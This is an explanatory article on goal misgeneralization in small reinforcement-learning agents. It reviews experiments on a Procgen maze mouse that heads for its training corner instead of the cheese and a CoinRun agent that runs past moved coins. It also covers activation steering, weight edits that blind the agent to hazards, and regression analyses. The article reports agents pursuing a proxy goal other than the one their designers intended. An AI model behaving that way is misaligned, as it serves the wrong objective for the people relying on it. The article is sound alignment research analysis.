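# Tendencies that survive a change of goal in maze and CoinRun agents

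## What it means for a tendency to survive a change of goal

A goal-independent tendency is a trained agent's bias toward certain actions or places that stays roughly the same whichever target the agent is pursuing. The clearest candidates come from small neural networks that play simple video games. During training, the reward was always in the same part of the level. When researchers later moved the reward, hid it from the network or replaced it with an artificial target, the agents still tended to head toward its old location. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks with a few million parameters. The best-studied network steers a cartoon mouse through a maze.

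All of these agents were trained by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, some outcomes earn a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent chooses actions using a policy network, a neural network that turns an observation (here, a picture of the game) into a probability for each action. The picture passes through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer computes are its activations. Activations change with every picture, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. The last layer produces a score for each action, called a logit. To get probabilities, the network exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An action whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times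 as likely.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts competently in new situations but pursues something other than the goal that earned it reward in training. Examples in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) include the maze mouse and an agent for the platform game CoinRun that runs past the coin to the end of the level.

### The maze network

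The maze game belongs to Procgen, a set of games that generate their own levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes a mouse that must find the one piece of cheese in a maze, which can be anywhere from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. Kruskal's algorithm creates the maze by opening walls one at a time, skipping only those between squares that a path already joins, so the finished maze has no loops and no sealed-off parts.

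In the original game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of networks with the cheese confined to an area in the top-right corner, varying the size of that area between networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the network trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. This network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across an image and produces grids of activations called channels, each laid out like a coarse map of the image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers each.

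The network receives the whole maze at once as a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, so each square of the full 25 by 25 grid is about two and a half pixels wide. The network has no memory. The game doesn't require one, because nothing in it is hidden from the agent, as *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) points out about the same game. Without memory, the mouse cannot carry over a plan from earlier in the episode, so whatever draws it toward the corner has to arise afresh at every step from the parameters and the current image.

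Each episode starts with the mouse in the bottom-left corner. It can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of +10 and ends the episode. The training algorithm discounts later reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese 100 steps away still counts for about 90% of its full value, and the pressure toward short routes is only mild. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 generated levels.

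In a large maze of this kind, the mouse spends most of an episode far from the top-right 5 by 5 squares (the historical goal region), and during that time "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" nearly always lead to the same move. The exact position of the cheese matters only in the last few squares. Training therefore rewarded both habits, and they seldom conflicted.

To test the two habits against each other, an experimenter needs a maze where they lead to different moves. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares. Mini and colleagues call the route from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner the top-right path. The route to the cheese follows this path for some distance and then branches off, unless the cheese lies on the path. The square where the two routes split is the decision square. A maze has at most one, because the routes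 could only meet again by forming a loop. Some mazes have none, and there a mouse that reaches the cheese may have been following the cheese, the corner or both. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes, dropped those without a decision square and those with cheese in the historical goal region, and had 5,239 runs left.

### Four ways to change a goal

"Changing the goal" can mean four different operations on such an agent, and they don't license the same conclusions.

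The simplest way to change the goal is to move the reward object. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with cheese in the upper-right corner, then placed the cheese at random. This changes the picture and what counts as success, but not the agent. Its parameters are the same, and its activations differ only as they would for any new picture. If the network had learned to head for the corner and disregard cheese, moving the cheese would leave the agent's goal unchanged. Only the designers' goal would have changed, so it would be odd to say that a tendency had survived a change of goal. Langosco and colleagues describe their result in roughly these terms. The intended objective was the cheese, and the behavioural objective, the one the agent appears to optimize, was the upper-right corner. Moving the cheese cannot by itself distinguish a mouse whose one goal is the corner from a mouse that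 follows cheese and also tends to head for the corner.

The remaining operations all act on the agent's internals. An experimenter can weaken the agent's response to the reward object while the object stays in view. Mini and colleagues did this by activation steering, which means editing a network's activations while it runs, without retraining. They subtracted the difference that the cheese normally makes to the activations, so the later layers received activations that largely lacked its influence, and the mouse became much less likely to turn toward the cheese. If the mouse then goes to the corner, its tendency to go there does not depend on the part of the signal that the edit removed.

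An experimenter can also override the internal target. Some channels in the maze network have high values at the position on their map where the cheese is. By writing a high value at another position, Mini and colleagues could often draw the mouse to a square they chose. This comes closest to the test that the definition of a goal-independent tendency requires, because it changes the agent's target while keeping the maze and the parameters the same. One can then check whether some targets are harder to reach simply because of their location.

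Finally, one can train the agent on a new goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents for 3 million steps to seek one coloured shape, then for 3 million more to seek another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. However, these preferences were for colours and shapes, not for a part of the maze.

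Both kinds of activation edit last only while the experimenter applies them, and they leave every parameter unchanged, including those that produce the lean. Further training changes parameters, so it could in principle remove the lean along with the old goal. Surviving training is therefore a harder test than surviving an edit, but only if the new task penalized the old tendency. If the new target also lies in the top right, a lean in that direction doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so there is little pressure during training to remove it.

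### A fixed lean at a single fork

A small model makes it easier to see what each of these experiments can show. Assume that the score of each action is a sum of two parts:

action score = pull of the current target + fixed lean

The pull, *T*, goes to whichever action leads toward the target, wherever the target happens to be. The lean, *L*, goes to whichever action leads toward the top-right corner, and it is the same for every target. In the model, *L* is the goal-independent tendency. (A lean could also attach to the actions "up" and "right" themselves and not to the corner as a place. The two versions disagree wherever the route to the corner first runs down or left.)

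Suppose an agent reaches a fork with two exits, one of which leads to the corner, and we ignore the options of turning back and standing still. The target's pull is 2 logits and the lean is 1.5. If one exit's score exceeds the other's by *d*, the agent takes that exit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), the logistic function.

| Where the target lies | Score of the corner exit | Score of the other exit | Agent takes the corner exit | Agent takes the target's exit |
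|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the corner side | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 0 | 97% | 97% |
| On the other side | 1.5 | 2 | 38% | 62% |
| No target | 1.5 | 0 | 82% | – |

The agent pursues its target equally hard in the first two rows but succeeds 97% of the time in one and 62% in the other. Only the middle row describes a decision square, where the target and the corner lie in different directions.

Decision squares alone are not enough to find the lean. An agent with a pull of 2 and an opposing lean of 1.5 chooses the target 62% of the time, and so does an agent with a pull of 0.5 and no lean. Adding forks where the target lies on the corner side helps distinguish them. The first agent's log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 3.5 at these forks and 0.5 at decision squares. Half the sum of these values is the pull, 2, and half their difference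 is the lean, 1.5.

That calculation assumes that the target pulls equally hard in both places, which is doubtful for the real mouse. Mini and colleagues found that cheese was more likely to attract the mouse when it was near the decision square or near the top-right corner. An agent with no lean would produce the same 97% and 62% if cheese exerted a pull of 3.5 near the corner and 0.5 elsewhere. The trial with no target distinguishes the two agents, because the one with a lean takes the corner exit 82% of the time and the one without takes it half the time.

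Testing the agent without a target is not enough to establish a fixed lean, because heading for the corner might be a fallback that the network uses only when no cheese is in view. Such an agent could also choose the corner 82% of the time with no target. Once a target appeared, however, the fallback would switch off, and with a pull of 2 the agent would succeed 88% of the time on either side. The case for a fixed lean therefore needs both a preference for the corner without a target and unequal success with one, and the sizes of the two effects should agree. If the no-target figure were 95% where the other two rows imply 82%, the presence of a target would be suppressing part of the lean, so the lean would not be fixed.

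Percentages can also mislead about whether a lean has changed. If the target's pull rises from 2 to 4 while the lean stays at 1.5, the success rates become 99.6% and 92%, and the gap between the two sides shrinks from 35 percentage points to about 7. If the pull instead falls to 0.5 with the same lean, the agent takes the corner exit at a decision square 73% of the time, up from 38%. So when an experiment weakens the response to cheese and the agent then goes to the corner more often, its lean toward the corner may not have changed.

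All of these numbers are invented, and the model is a way to interpret evidence, not a finding about any network. Brown and Young published a similar model. They gave each object a score for each agent, then applied the same logistic function to the difference between two scores to get the chance that the agent goes to one object and not the other. On pairs of objects held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of cases. So a rule of this form can describe the choices of at least some small maze agents fairly well. But the scores are only for objects, with no term for a place or a direction, so the fit is not evidence for a fixed lean.

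A network with 15 layers also doesn't have to add up competing pushes in this way. It might select one destination, the cheese in 62% of cases and the corner in the other 38%, and head there with no competing push. At a single fork, that agent would be indistinguishable from the additive one.

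## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with saw blades, moving enemies and other hazards in between. Touching a hazard kills the character. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin earns reward.

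Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version of CoinRun, in which the coin gives a reward of 10 and sits next to a wall at the end of the level. The view scrolls with the character, so the coin is out of the picture for most of a run. Even an agent that pursued only the coin would have to travel right for a long way without seeing it, so any good policy for this game includes a rightward default. The maze network receives a picture of the whole maze, so the mouse could in principle head for the cheese from its first step.

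### How often the agent misses the coin

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. The trained agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, often leaving the coin behind. The behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds.

Langosco and colleagues plot how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end, but they don't state the rate in the text. Because a character crossing a level will touch some coins by accident, they compare the rate with how often an agent would miss a coin that was invisible to it. The trained agent's miss rate was lower than this baseline, even when training had always put the coin at the end. This suggests that the coin had some influence on the agent, but it isn't conclusive, because episodes in which the character died or got stuck also don't count as misses. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization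 With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) therefore probably goes too far in saying that the agent completely ignores the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and gave exact figures. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and the failures include levels where it died. For comparison, a scripted agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, which the script lacks. Because the two agents differ in more than their response to coins, the comparison can't show whether the coin attracts the trained agent. The invisible-coin baseline is better suited to that question. Armstrong and colleagues also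 had a stake in the result, since most of the paper promotes a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI as the remedy.

Neither miss rate measures how strongly the agent tends to run right, because in many levels the coin lies on the rightward route. An agent that seeks the coin and one that only runs right will both collect it in these levels, which are like mazes without a decision square.

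Langosco and colleagues also trained new agents on levels where the coin was sometimes elsewhere. The first version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), randomized the coin's position in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, and the 2022 version extends the range to 20%. Randomizing just 2%, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin. adamShimi, commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post about the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), read the plot as a fall to about a third. He also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share of randomized levels rose. He guessed that a network trained on a few such levels learns that running right is not enough before it has learned to do anything more complicated.

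Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that even less variety can prevent it. They trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it went on to collect coins placed anywhere. But these were separate agents trained on varied levels from the start, so the results show how to avoid the failure, not what happens to an existing tendency when the goal changes. An agent with a high collection rate could also still have a tendency to move right. It still has to find coins that are off the screen, and a strong enough attraction to visible coins would hide the tendency.

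### Right, the wall or the coin at the end

At least three descriptions fit the agent's behavior in the training levels equally well. The agent might have learned to move right. It might have learned to reach the end wall, which Langosco and colleagues describe as tall and left-facing. Or it might have learned to get the coin but be unable to recognize one that isn't at the end of a level. In that case, its goal would still be the coin, and it would fail because it couldn't perceive the coin correctly.

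The choice matters because a tendency to take the action "right" and a tendency to go to a particular place could persist or disappear separately. The 2021 and 2022 versions of the paper both describe the learned objective sometimes as "move right" and sometimes as reaching the right-hand end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses the second description, giving the same experiment as an example of an agent that learned to go to the end of the level.

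The 2022 version adds an experiment to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall". Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there, or turn back after passing it. In all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, it kept moving right, through the wall.

This is good evidence that the agent doesn't need a wall ahead to keep moving right. It is weaker evidence that the agent wasn't attracted to the wall. In training, the end wall was always to the character's right, so the network never had to learn to turn around for it. The network also has no memory, so a wall that is out of view can't affect what the agent does next. An agent that treated the wall as a target, and moved right whenever no target was ahead, could behave the same way.

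The same difficulty affects the most vivid evidence about the coin. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent repeatedly jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it. But in ordinary levels, the coin is never behind the character. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that coins never appeared in the left half of the images their own CoinRun agent received. Failing to turn back for a coin is therefore partly a failure to respond to an unfamiliar image. Passing below a coin that lies ahead is better evidence that coins don't attract the agent.

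The permeable wall does not test whether the agent recognizes coins only at the end of a level. An experimenter could test this by putting a coin beside a copy of the end wall in the middle of a level and checking whether the agent detours for the two together but not for either alone.

### The value estimate and the policy

The CoinRun networks have two outputs, the policy (or actor) and the critic. The critic produces a value estimate, a prediction of the discounted reward still to come. The training algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether actions turned out better or worse than expected. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, the agent does not use it to choose moves, so the two outputs can diverge even though they share the same convolutional layers.

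Langosco and colleagues first checked whether the critic tracks the coin. They took 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of levels, and from beyond the end, with and without a coin in view, and averaged the critic's value estimates. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. One would expect this of a well-trained critic, since in training the reward was close and most of the hazards were past. The critic's mistake is that the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates at any stage.

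Nothing in training forced the critic to separate the coin from its surroundings. Hilton and colleagues illustrate this with the coin and the long wall, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. A network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with similar results. It could also put the full 2% on the wall. Moving the coin would then leave the value estimate unchanged, as Langosco and colleagues observed.

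The permeable wall then revealed that the policy and the critic had learned different things. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the policy kept moving the character right, away from the position with the highest value. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic learned "move to the wall" as a substitute for the coin, while the policy learned "move right". In an unmodified level, this difference is hidden because the wall stops the character.

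Past the wall, both outputs are based on images that training never included, so it is hard to tell how much we can infer about ordinary play from the critic's higher value estimates at the wall. Still, an observer who used those estimates to infer this agent's target would have predicted that it would stay at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times.

An earlier attempt to interpret a CoinRun network gave less clear results. Hilton and colleagues had built an interface that highlights the parts of an image that raise or lower the network's value estimate, and in ordinary levels the coin raised it. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer did. Instead of the feature that had detected coins, they found several that mixed coins with saw blades or coloured ground, so the network's detection of coins seemed to depend on context.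 This is consistent with an agent that recognizes coins only in their usual place.

In a comment on the post, Hilton gave two reasons for caution. The network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, which draws the character's speed in a corner of the image, but the test levels came from the Procgen version, which doesn't. The test images therefore differed from the training images in more than the position of the coin. Also, jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels to choose which features to display, so they might have left out a coin feature with a weaker effect.

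### Blinding the agent to hazards

Hilton and colleagues removed part of what their own network responded to, which nobody in the coin experiments had done. They had trained the network for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as the agents of Langosco and colleagues, and it failed about 1 level in 200.

The third of its five convolutional layers has 32 channels. Hilton and colleagues looked for combinations of channels that responded to particular objects and found one for saw blades and another for enemies moving left. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations, which one can write as a vector *v* of 32 numbers. To blind the agent to an object, they built the matrix

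*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ / ‖*v*‖²

where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying an activation vector by *P* subtracts the part that lies along *v* and leaves the rest alone. They then multiplied the next layer's weights by *P*, so that this layer could no longer receive the signal. Each *v* lay almost entirely on a single channel, so the edit was close to setting the weights that read this channel to zero. Unlike activation steering, this edit changed the parameters permanently.

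They ran each version on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by the object that killed the character. They also tested the unedited network on levels with invisible saw blades.

| Version | Saw blade | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to saw blades | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
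| Original network, invisible saw blades | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mostly raised deaths from the hazard it targeted. The edit for enemies moving left also raised deaths from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. The edits only partly blinded the agent to hazards. Making saw blades invisible caused two and a half times as many failures as the saw blade edit did, so the network must have other ways of detecting saw blades.

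Hilton and colleagues did not measure rightward travel separately, but their figures suggest that it survived. The coin was still at the far right, so the agent had to cross a level to finish it. The agent blind to saw blades finished about 87% of levels, and the one blind to enemies moving left finished about 94%. If either edit had made the agent stop or wander, levels would have run out of time. Those failures should have appeared in the "several or other" column, which stayed below 0.1%.

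So in this network, an edit can make the agent worse at avoiding a hazard while leaving its progress toward the end of the level largely intact. The edit doesn't show what drives that progress, because the coin and the right-hand end were in the same place throughout, and the agent has to avoid saw blades on the way to its target, whatever the target is. The same layer also has a direction that responds to coins, so a more informative edit would use it to blind the agent to them. If the edited agent still crossed the level, its rightward movement would not depend on that coin signal.

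When jbkjr and Langosco ran the published network, unedited, on levels with moved coins, it went past the coins to the end of the level, as their own agents did, even though a coin in its usual place raised its value estimate. A network can evidently contain a signal for an object without having a policy that detours to reach it.

### Whether the agent's own goal changed

Moving the coin, like moving the cheese, did not give the agent a new goal. The experiment therefore shows that the agent's tendency to move right persists when it no longer serves the designers' intended goal. To show that the tendency is independent of the agent's own goal, researchers would need to observe the agent pursuing two different targets and find the same tendency each time.

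Armstrong and colleagues came closer to such a test, though they had a different aim. Their algorithm compared the training levels with unrewarded test levels and produced two hypotheses about what had been rewarded, reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. A human chose once between the two, and the agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the coin reward. Afterwards it collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent, and it turned back for a coin where the standard agent had stayed stuck at the wall.

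This agent acquired a new target but still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those failures could come from a leftover tendency to move right. Others could be deaths, or could result from the second round of training being only one two-thousandth as long as the first. Armstrong and colleagues don't separate these causes. One way to do so would be to compare how often the agent gets coins to the character's left and to its right at equal distances, and to repeat the comparison throughout the second round of training.

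## The maze agent when the cheese is moved

The maze mouse responds to its reward object much more clearly than the CoinRun agent does. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 runs that Mini and colleagues kept, each a single episode of the unedited network in a different maze. They kept only mazes with a decision square, which leaves out those where the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the success rate over all mazes is probably higher.

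When the two habits from training conflict, then, the mouse usually reaches the cheese. But it may not have gone to the corner in all of the other 28.6% of runs, because there are other ways to miss the cheese.

### Cheese, corner or neither

The game generates each maze from a number called a seed. In the maze from seed 0, the mouse tends to reach neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. It moves toward the top right but settles on the right-hand side, far below the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The researchers found several other mazes like this. They had expected the mouse to have two goals, the cheese and the corner, and at first dismissed these mazes as exceptions. The behaviour seems uncommon. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a project on the same network, describes outcomes other than the cheese and the corner as very rare.

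The mouse can get stuck partway because the network has no memory, so it gives the same action probabilities every time the mouse stands on a given square of a given maze. If the most likely move on one square is up and the most likely move on the square above is down, the mouse will hover between them. This doesn't explain why the network produces such a trap partway and not at the corner.

If the network were simply steering the mouse to the top-right corner, the mouse should have kept going. A route to the corner always exists, and in other mazes the network follows such routes through many turns. It can also follow the rest of the route in seed 0, because adding the top-right vector to its activations (covered in the next section) takes the mouse to the extreme top right. So the tendency may be toward a broader area than the corner, such as the right-hand side of the maze, or it may fade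 before the mouse reaches the corner. Either way, a preference for the corner exit at a decision square is evidence about the direction the mouse takes, but not that it would go all the way to the corner.

A bias toward the actions "up" and "right" would be simpler still. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested part of this idea on one of the maze networks of Langosco and colleagues, using hand-drawn mazes. In a maze without cheese, the network gave "up" a probability above 80%, which fits both a habit of going up and a tendency to head for the corner. In another maze, where the mouse could go up or turn left toward the corner, the network chose left with 96% probability. So it doesn't simply prefer going up, and its choice depends partly on where a route leads.

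Their other mazes are harder to interpret. With cheese in the bottom left, the mouse moved right with 69% probability. When Trim and Grayston started the mouse in the top-right corner, with a straightforward path to the cheese, it moved down with about 51% probability and left, toward the cheese, with less than 10%. That mouse was neither staying in the corner nor going to the cheese. Each result comes from a single maze, so it shows that a behaviour can occur but not how often.

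### Three distances that predict the outcome

The mouse's choice depends on the layout of the maze. In one maze, the mouse heads for the top-right corner even from three squares above the cheese. Mini and colleagues used logistic regression to find out which features of a layout matter. This method predicts the log-odds of an outcome from a constant plus a weighted sum of measurements. They fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes and tested the predictions on the remaining 20%, repeating this with different random splits.

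They started with 11 measurements. Ten were distances between five pairs of landmarks, with each pair measured both in a straight line and in steps along the maze. The landmarks were the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right 5 by 5 region. The eleventh measurement was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the full game grid.

A rule that always predicts "reaches the cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. Six of the measurements did better than this when used individually, and all six were distances from the cheese to something else. The best was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right 5 by 5 region, with 77.5%. The distances between the decision square and the corner and the position of the cheese in the game grid did no better than the simple rule. The result for cheese position is only weak evidence against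 the idea that the network just favours cheese in one part of the picture, because cheese in the top left or bottom right can also be far from the bottom-left corner.

Three distances remained in the final model. The corner distance is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square. The other two run from the decision square to the cheese, one counted in steps and the other in a straight line. Together they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

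log-odds of reaching the cheese = 1.355 − 1.405 × corner distance − 0.577 × steps to cheese − 0.516 × straight-line distance to cheese

The regression must have used rescaled distances. If the distances were in squares, the predicted chance of the mouse reaching cheese ten squares from the corner would be less than 1 in 100,000, and the mouse reaches such cheese regularly. When all three rescaled distances are zero, the predicted chance of reaching the cheese is 79%. For each distance, the table gives the predicted chance after that distance increases by one unit, and the regression's accuracy without that distance.

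| Distance | Coefficient | Predicted chance after a one-unit increase | Accuracy without this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 49% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −0.577 | 69% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 70% | 81.7% |

Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs. All three coefficients are negative, so greater distance makes the mouse less likely to get the cheese, but the reasons probably differ among the three.

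The negative coefficient for steps is the least surprising. Discounting makes distant cheese worth slightly less, and a longer route gives the mouse more chances to go wrong because it samples each move from the network's probabilities. The second effect could produce a negative coefficient even if the mouse's choice at the decision square never changed. The researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The network then became much less likely to choose the cheese exit at the decision square, so the number of steps does seem to affect the choice itself.

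The sign for straight-line distance means that, when two pieces of cheese are the same number of steps away, the mouse is more likely to go to the one that is closer in a straight line. This would be odd for an agent trained only to reach its reward sooner, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to cheese activates the network's pursuit of it.

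The corner distance matters most. Without it, accuracy drops to 75.9%, only 4.5 percentage points better than always predicting success. Its sign means that the mouse is more likely to get cheese nearer the corner when both distances from the decision square are held equal. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the top right. In another, it passed up cheese only two squares away, near the bottom-left start. An obvious explanation is that training never included cheese far from the corner, so the network only had to learn to turn toward cheese near it.

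The layout affects the mouse's choice, so the pull of the cheese, the lean toward the corner, or both must vary with the layout. We can't determine which from the regression. When the cheese is near the corner, its pull might be stronger or the lean might be weaker, and either would make the mouse choose the cheese more often.

Predictions based on the three distances are 82.4% accurate, which removes a bit more than a third of the errors that the simple rule makes. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the mouse acts partly at random and ran through each maze only once. This predictability shows that the odds depend on the maze. Mini and colleagues also take it as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, but a network that added up two influences of varying strength would be just as predictable as one that switched between goals.

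### The objection from correlated distances

The team's first published analysis included a fourth distance, the straight line from the decision square to the top-right 5 by 5 region. Its model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 83.3% of the time, on a sample where the mouse did so in 69.1% of runs. The fourth distance had a coefficient of +1.326, so in this model the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was farther from the region. The researchers had expected a negative coefficient, because a decision square far from the region looks less like the situations where the network earned its reward. The coefficient was negative when the distance was used alone, and they said they didn't understand why the sign changed.

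A commenter pointed out that the distances were correlated, which can make even the sign of a coefficient misleading. When two measurements nearly always rise and fall together, the regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight with little change in its predictions. Only the few mazes where the measurements differ determine how the weight is divided. This is a risk here because the two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886.

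A standard way to measure the problem is the variance inflation factor. For each measurement, it is

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of that measurement's variation that the other measurements can predict. A VIF of 1 means no overlap, and Mini and colleagues treat anything above 4 as a warning sign. With all six of the individually useful distances in the model, every VIF was above 5. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the top-right region, which are almost the same measurement, had VIFs of about 108.

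The final three distances are less collinear. The corner distance has a VIF of 1.05, so it is nearly independent of the other two, and collinearity can't explain the negative sign of its coefficient. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have VIFs of about 4.65, still above the warning level.

The researchers had no rigorous method for this situation, so they looked for distances that kept the same sign throughout. Mini and colleagues fitted the six-distance model on 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the final three kept their signs. They also fitted models to 200 random subsets of the six distances and report that the three never changed sign there either. An earlier account of this test mentions a few sign changes for the corner distance, which would not be surprising in subsets that also included its near-duplicate. (The paper also prints the straight-line distance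 to the cheese with a coefficient of +0.523 in the six-distance model. The earlier account has −0.523, and since the paper describes this sign as stable, the plus is probably a misprint.)

These checks make the corner distance and the number of steps fairly convincing as predictors. The straight-line distance to the cheese is less certain. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing it from the model did not reduce accuracy. Editing a maze so that only this distance changes is also hard, and the few attempts gave mixed results. This uncertainty matters because the distance is the team's main evidence that the mouse responds to how close the cheese looks, and not just to how long it takes to reach.

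Mini and colleagues found that adding a fourth distance to the final three could raise accuracy slightly, but always with a reversed sign. They took this as a reason to distrust the addition and eventually dropped it as a statistical artefact. That was reasonable, since the fourth distance also predicted nothing on its own.

But another commenter suggested a plausible explanation for the positive sign. If the mouse is less inclined to go to the corner when the corner is far away, it should get the cheese more often in those mazes, and the lean would vary with distance. A distance can also have no predictive value on its own but become informative when combined with other variables, if two effects cancel out until the model accounts for one of them. So the sign change is a reason not to trust the coefficient, but it isn't evidence that the distance to the corner has no effect on the lean.

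### Networks trained with cheese in wider regions

If the tendency to go to the corner comes from where the cheese was in training, a larger training region should weaken it. Langosco and colleagues had found that networks trained with cheese in larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

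Mini and colleagues studied 15 of these networks, numbered by the width of the training region in squares. Networks 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region, so there was nothing to predict. This makes sense for network 1, which never needed to look for cheese because it was always on the same corner square during training. Network 2 had only a few squares to check once it reached the corner. The researchers fitted the three-distance model to about 550 mazes for each of the other 13 networks.

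| Training region | Corner distance | Steps to cheese | Straight-line distance to cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 by 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 by 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 by 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 by 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 by 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 by 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 by 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
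| 11 by 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 by 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 by 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 by 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | 0.150 |
| 15 by 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

The 5 by 5 network is the same one used in the main analysis, so comparing its results gives a rough idea of how noisy these numbers are. With 5,239 mazes, its coefficients were −0.577 for steps and −0.516 for straight-line distance. With about 550 mazes, they were −0.348 and −0.745. Differences of this size between networks may therefore be noise.

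The corner distance has a negative coefficient in all 13 networks, between about −1.2 and −2.3, and it doesn't shrink as the region grows. It averages −1.59 for regions up to 8 by 8 and −1.77 for larger ones. The number of steps is also consistently negative. The straight-line distance to the cheese again looks weakest: its coefficient is within 0.05 of zero in five networks and positive in one. (Exact zeros appear because the regression penalizes large coefficients and removes measurements that add too little.)

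The link between the corner and success is not limited to the network that the team studied most closely. The 15 by 15 network also sometimes goes to the top right and misses the cheese, even though its training region covered every square in many of the smaller mazes. This suggests that learning to follow cheese over a wide area doesn't completely remove the older habit.

The steady coefficients describe how the odds of success change with the corner distance, not how often the network fails, so they do not show that the corner tendency has constant strength. A network that misses the cheese in 3% of mazes can have the same coefficient as one that misses it in 30%, if their failures are concentrated in the same way in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner.

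Cheese far from the corner is also in an unfamiliar place, outside the region where cheese appeared during training. A network with no attraction to the corner might still fail to respond to such cheese, and that alone would make the coefficient on corner distance negative. Widening the region moves this boundary but doesn't remove it, because the larger mazes still contain squares outside a 15 by 15 region.

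Maze size, which was not among the 11 measurements, is another possible cause. Cheese can be close to the corner in a maze of any size, but it can be far away only in a large maze, and large mazes also have longer routes and more forks. Hand-edited mazes can hold maze size fixed, but the team used them informally and did not report an effect size for the corner distance.

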